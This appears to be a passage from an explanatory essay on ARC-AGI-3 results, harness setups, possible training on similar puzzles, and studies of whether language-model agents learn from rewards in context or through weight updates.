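The list omits the setup used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%. It was presumably the adapted setup, since the model scored 81.2% with the other one.

The two setups differ in what information the model keeps. In the standard one, it keeps any notes it writes in its replies but loses its hidden reasoning after each move. The adapted setup uses software that the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, this software preserves the reasoning and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off. OpenAI had argued for both changes in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

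ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup. With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapted setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so keeping a fuller record of the game probably helped too.

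The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people or animals, because people and animals don't lose their train of thought after every move.

At its highest effort on the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the best models have worked out how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected even a model that could solve the games to need more exploration than people.

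The score does not include the cost of thinking between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

### Building a model of the game

Astra's notes show part of how it adapted. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note listed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. It also added one that compared its predictions with what happened.

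This is model-based control, with the model built during play. Zeng, Wang and colleagues made the procedure explicit in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has a language model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it. The higher score is partly due to rerunning games that first scored below 80 and keeping the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and anyone designing such software can study them.

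Schilling and colleagues doubted model-based methods because these methods learn slowly. A program largely avoids this problem if it covers only one game, is written from a few dozen observations, and is corrected when it fails.

Smaller open models can use similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran on one graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's open-source contest. Its agents tested ideas about the rules with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, reusable scripts and ruled-out ideas. The record of ruled-out ideas lets an agent avoid the mistake of Ghosh and colleagues' DQN agent, which could repeat the same wrong guess about a picture.

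### Training on similar puzzles

A rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could partly reflect training on games of the same kind. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which are static puzzles on coloured grids. A company can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt included neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name.

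For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. Early tests showed that gains on familiar games may not carry over to others. The foundation took software that researchers had designed around three public games and tried it on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the software and 97.1% with it, but in another game the model scored 0.0% either way.

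The best evidence that similar training helped concerns Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have relied on what it already knew. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of a particular genre, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

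Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The results also come from a model that scored 30.2%, so they don't show how the later models reached much higher scores.

Those scores are unlikely to come from memorised solutions. Astra gained 37 points when it could keep a record of the game, which a model that already knew the answers would hardly need. Leaked games can't explain all the results either. Companies' models play the 55 official games over the internet, which carries a small risk of leakage, but Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56% on a different and more closely guarded set.

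However, training on many similar games could still have taught the models a general routine for exploring them. They would then resemble LocoFormer, which adapted quickly to bodies near the edge of its training range. The models would still be adjusting to each game, but the adjustment would be less novel than it appears. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so establishing how new a game is to one of these models is almost as hard as establishing how new a lost leg is to a cricket.

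### What the games leave out

Even with this doubt, the claim that artificial systems in general lack fluid adaptivity no longer holds. A model with frozen weights can enter a game without instructions, infer its rules and goal, and win in fewer moves than most people. Schilling and colleagues made a narrower claim about the established algorithms of deep reinforcement learning. Astra's success doesn't show that PPO, trained from random weights on one task, would do better than it did in the altered Atari games.

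The games also leave out time pressure and randomness, which animals have to deal with. Nothing changes until the player moves, so a model has unlimited time to choose each move. A walking robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 0.02 seconds for each, and it can't pause while it is falling. The games' mechanics are deterministic, so one observation can be enough to establish a rule. In the earlier example with two levers, the better lever failed on a fifth of trials, so the agent had to weigh several results.

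Because later levels build on earlier ones, the games mainly test adding rules rather than dropping them. In the maze, Astra learned about combat and patrols, but the routes it already knew remained useful. If a rule were reversed, Astra's record would be full of evidence for the old one. Such evidence did more harm than good to Yan and colleagues' much smaller models, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that large models avoid this problem.

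People took a median of about seven minutes per attempt, and the models' notes last only for the current game. The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent can build up knowledge over months, as an animal does in its territory.

### Imitating attempts instead of learning from reward

The ARC games give almost no feedback except when the agent completes a level. Many other tasks give a score after each attempt, and an agent can store its attempts and scores in its context. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn from those scores. In two sets of programming problems, the score was the share of tests a program passed. In a simulated science laboratory, it depended on the agent's progress through a series of actions.

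In the first experiment, one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, received a growing record of its own attempts with altered scores. One version reversed the scores, so that a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 10%. Other versions used random scores or left them out. In every version, the model did clearly better than it did without a record. Compared with accurate scores, reversed scores lowered its performance only slightly on the programming problems, and random or missing scores made almost no difference.

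In a second experiment, six models each saw a record of five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems. Kwon and colleagues counted a case as sensitive to reward if the model did better with true scores than with random scores, with reversed scores, and with no record. Only 14 of 360 cases met this standard. In 133 others, the record helped, but true scores did not beat both random and reversed scores.

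The count probably understates how much the scores matter, because it treats ties as insensitivity to the scores. If scores had no effect and ties never occurred, true scores would come first by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases where the record helped. They came first in less than a tenth, so many cases must have been ties. On some problems, the models may have succeeded equally often whatever the scores, leaving no room for true scores to help.

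A third experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a program from its record.

| What the model saw | Programs matching one of ten earlier attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3 |
| The attempts, without scores | 34.3 |
| The attempts, with true scores | 30.5 |
| The attempts, all marked as failures | about 27 |
| The attempts, with an instruction to try something different | about 30 |
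| A written summary of what went wrong | about 12 |

Seeing an attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, even when the attempt had failed. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate their records, and estimate that showing a score has about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. That estimate is based on the worst attempt. For the best attempt, the score had the larger effect. The model reproduced that attempt in 1.1% of programs without a record, 1.8% when it saw the attempt and 3.0% when it also saw the true score.

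Imitation would be a handicap in a reversal test, because just after the swap almost all the choices in the record are no longer rewarded. Kwon and colleagues didn't test such a swap, and they tested only small and mid-sized models that saw raw records. With the summary in the last row, models copied less than they did with no record at all, so agents that keep notes on rules, as Astra and Frieder's agents do, may be less affected.

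### Context, weights or both

An agent that works in the same place for a long time could also learn by updating its weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of simulated apps, the same science laboratory and a financial database. Within each environment, the tasks arrived one at a time, in five random orders. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each new task before it could learn from that task.

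The agent adapted through context by carrying complete records of earlier attempts into later tasks. Its weights were updated with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes attempts more likely if they scored above their group's average. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the context-management method that did best overall without weight updates.

| Adaptation | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
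|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Most of the gain came from context. The additional 2.2 points from updating the weights are uncertain, since the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing context that the researchers tried. Another method of updating the weights, which trained the model to imitate the predictions it made after seeing a successful attempt or feedback, did slightly worse on its own than no adaptation (27.1%).

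The two routes also changed behaviour differently. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how the apps worked or searching the code, because it could reuse what it had already found. But it also increasingly skipped checks that each new task required, such as querying the database before submitting an answer. Adding GRPO largely restored these queries, and the agent still saved time on familiar lookups elsewhere.

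Which records the agent kept also mattered. In the apps, an agent that kept only successful attempts solved about 78% of tasks, compared with 63% to 67% for one that also kept failures. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models tend to copy whatever they are shown. Selecting records by their score uses the reward without relying on the model to interpret it. But in the code repository, keeping failures worked slightly better, perhaps because successes there were rare.

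These environments did not change while the agent worked. The best policy without weight updates scored 49.4% by storing successful attempts until the memory was full and then adding no more. Replacing the oldest successes with newer ones scored 47.9%. If the rules changed, replacement would probably do better, because an agent that had stopped updating its memory would keep relying on attempts that succeeded under the old rules.
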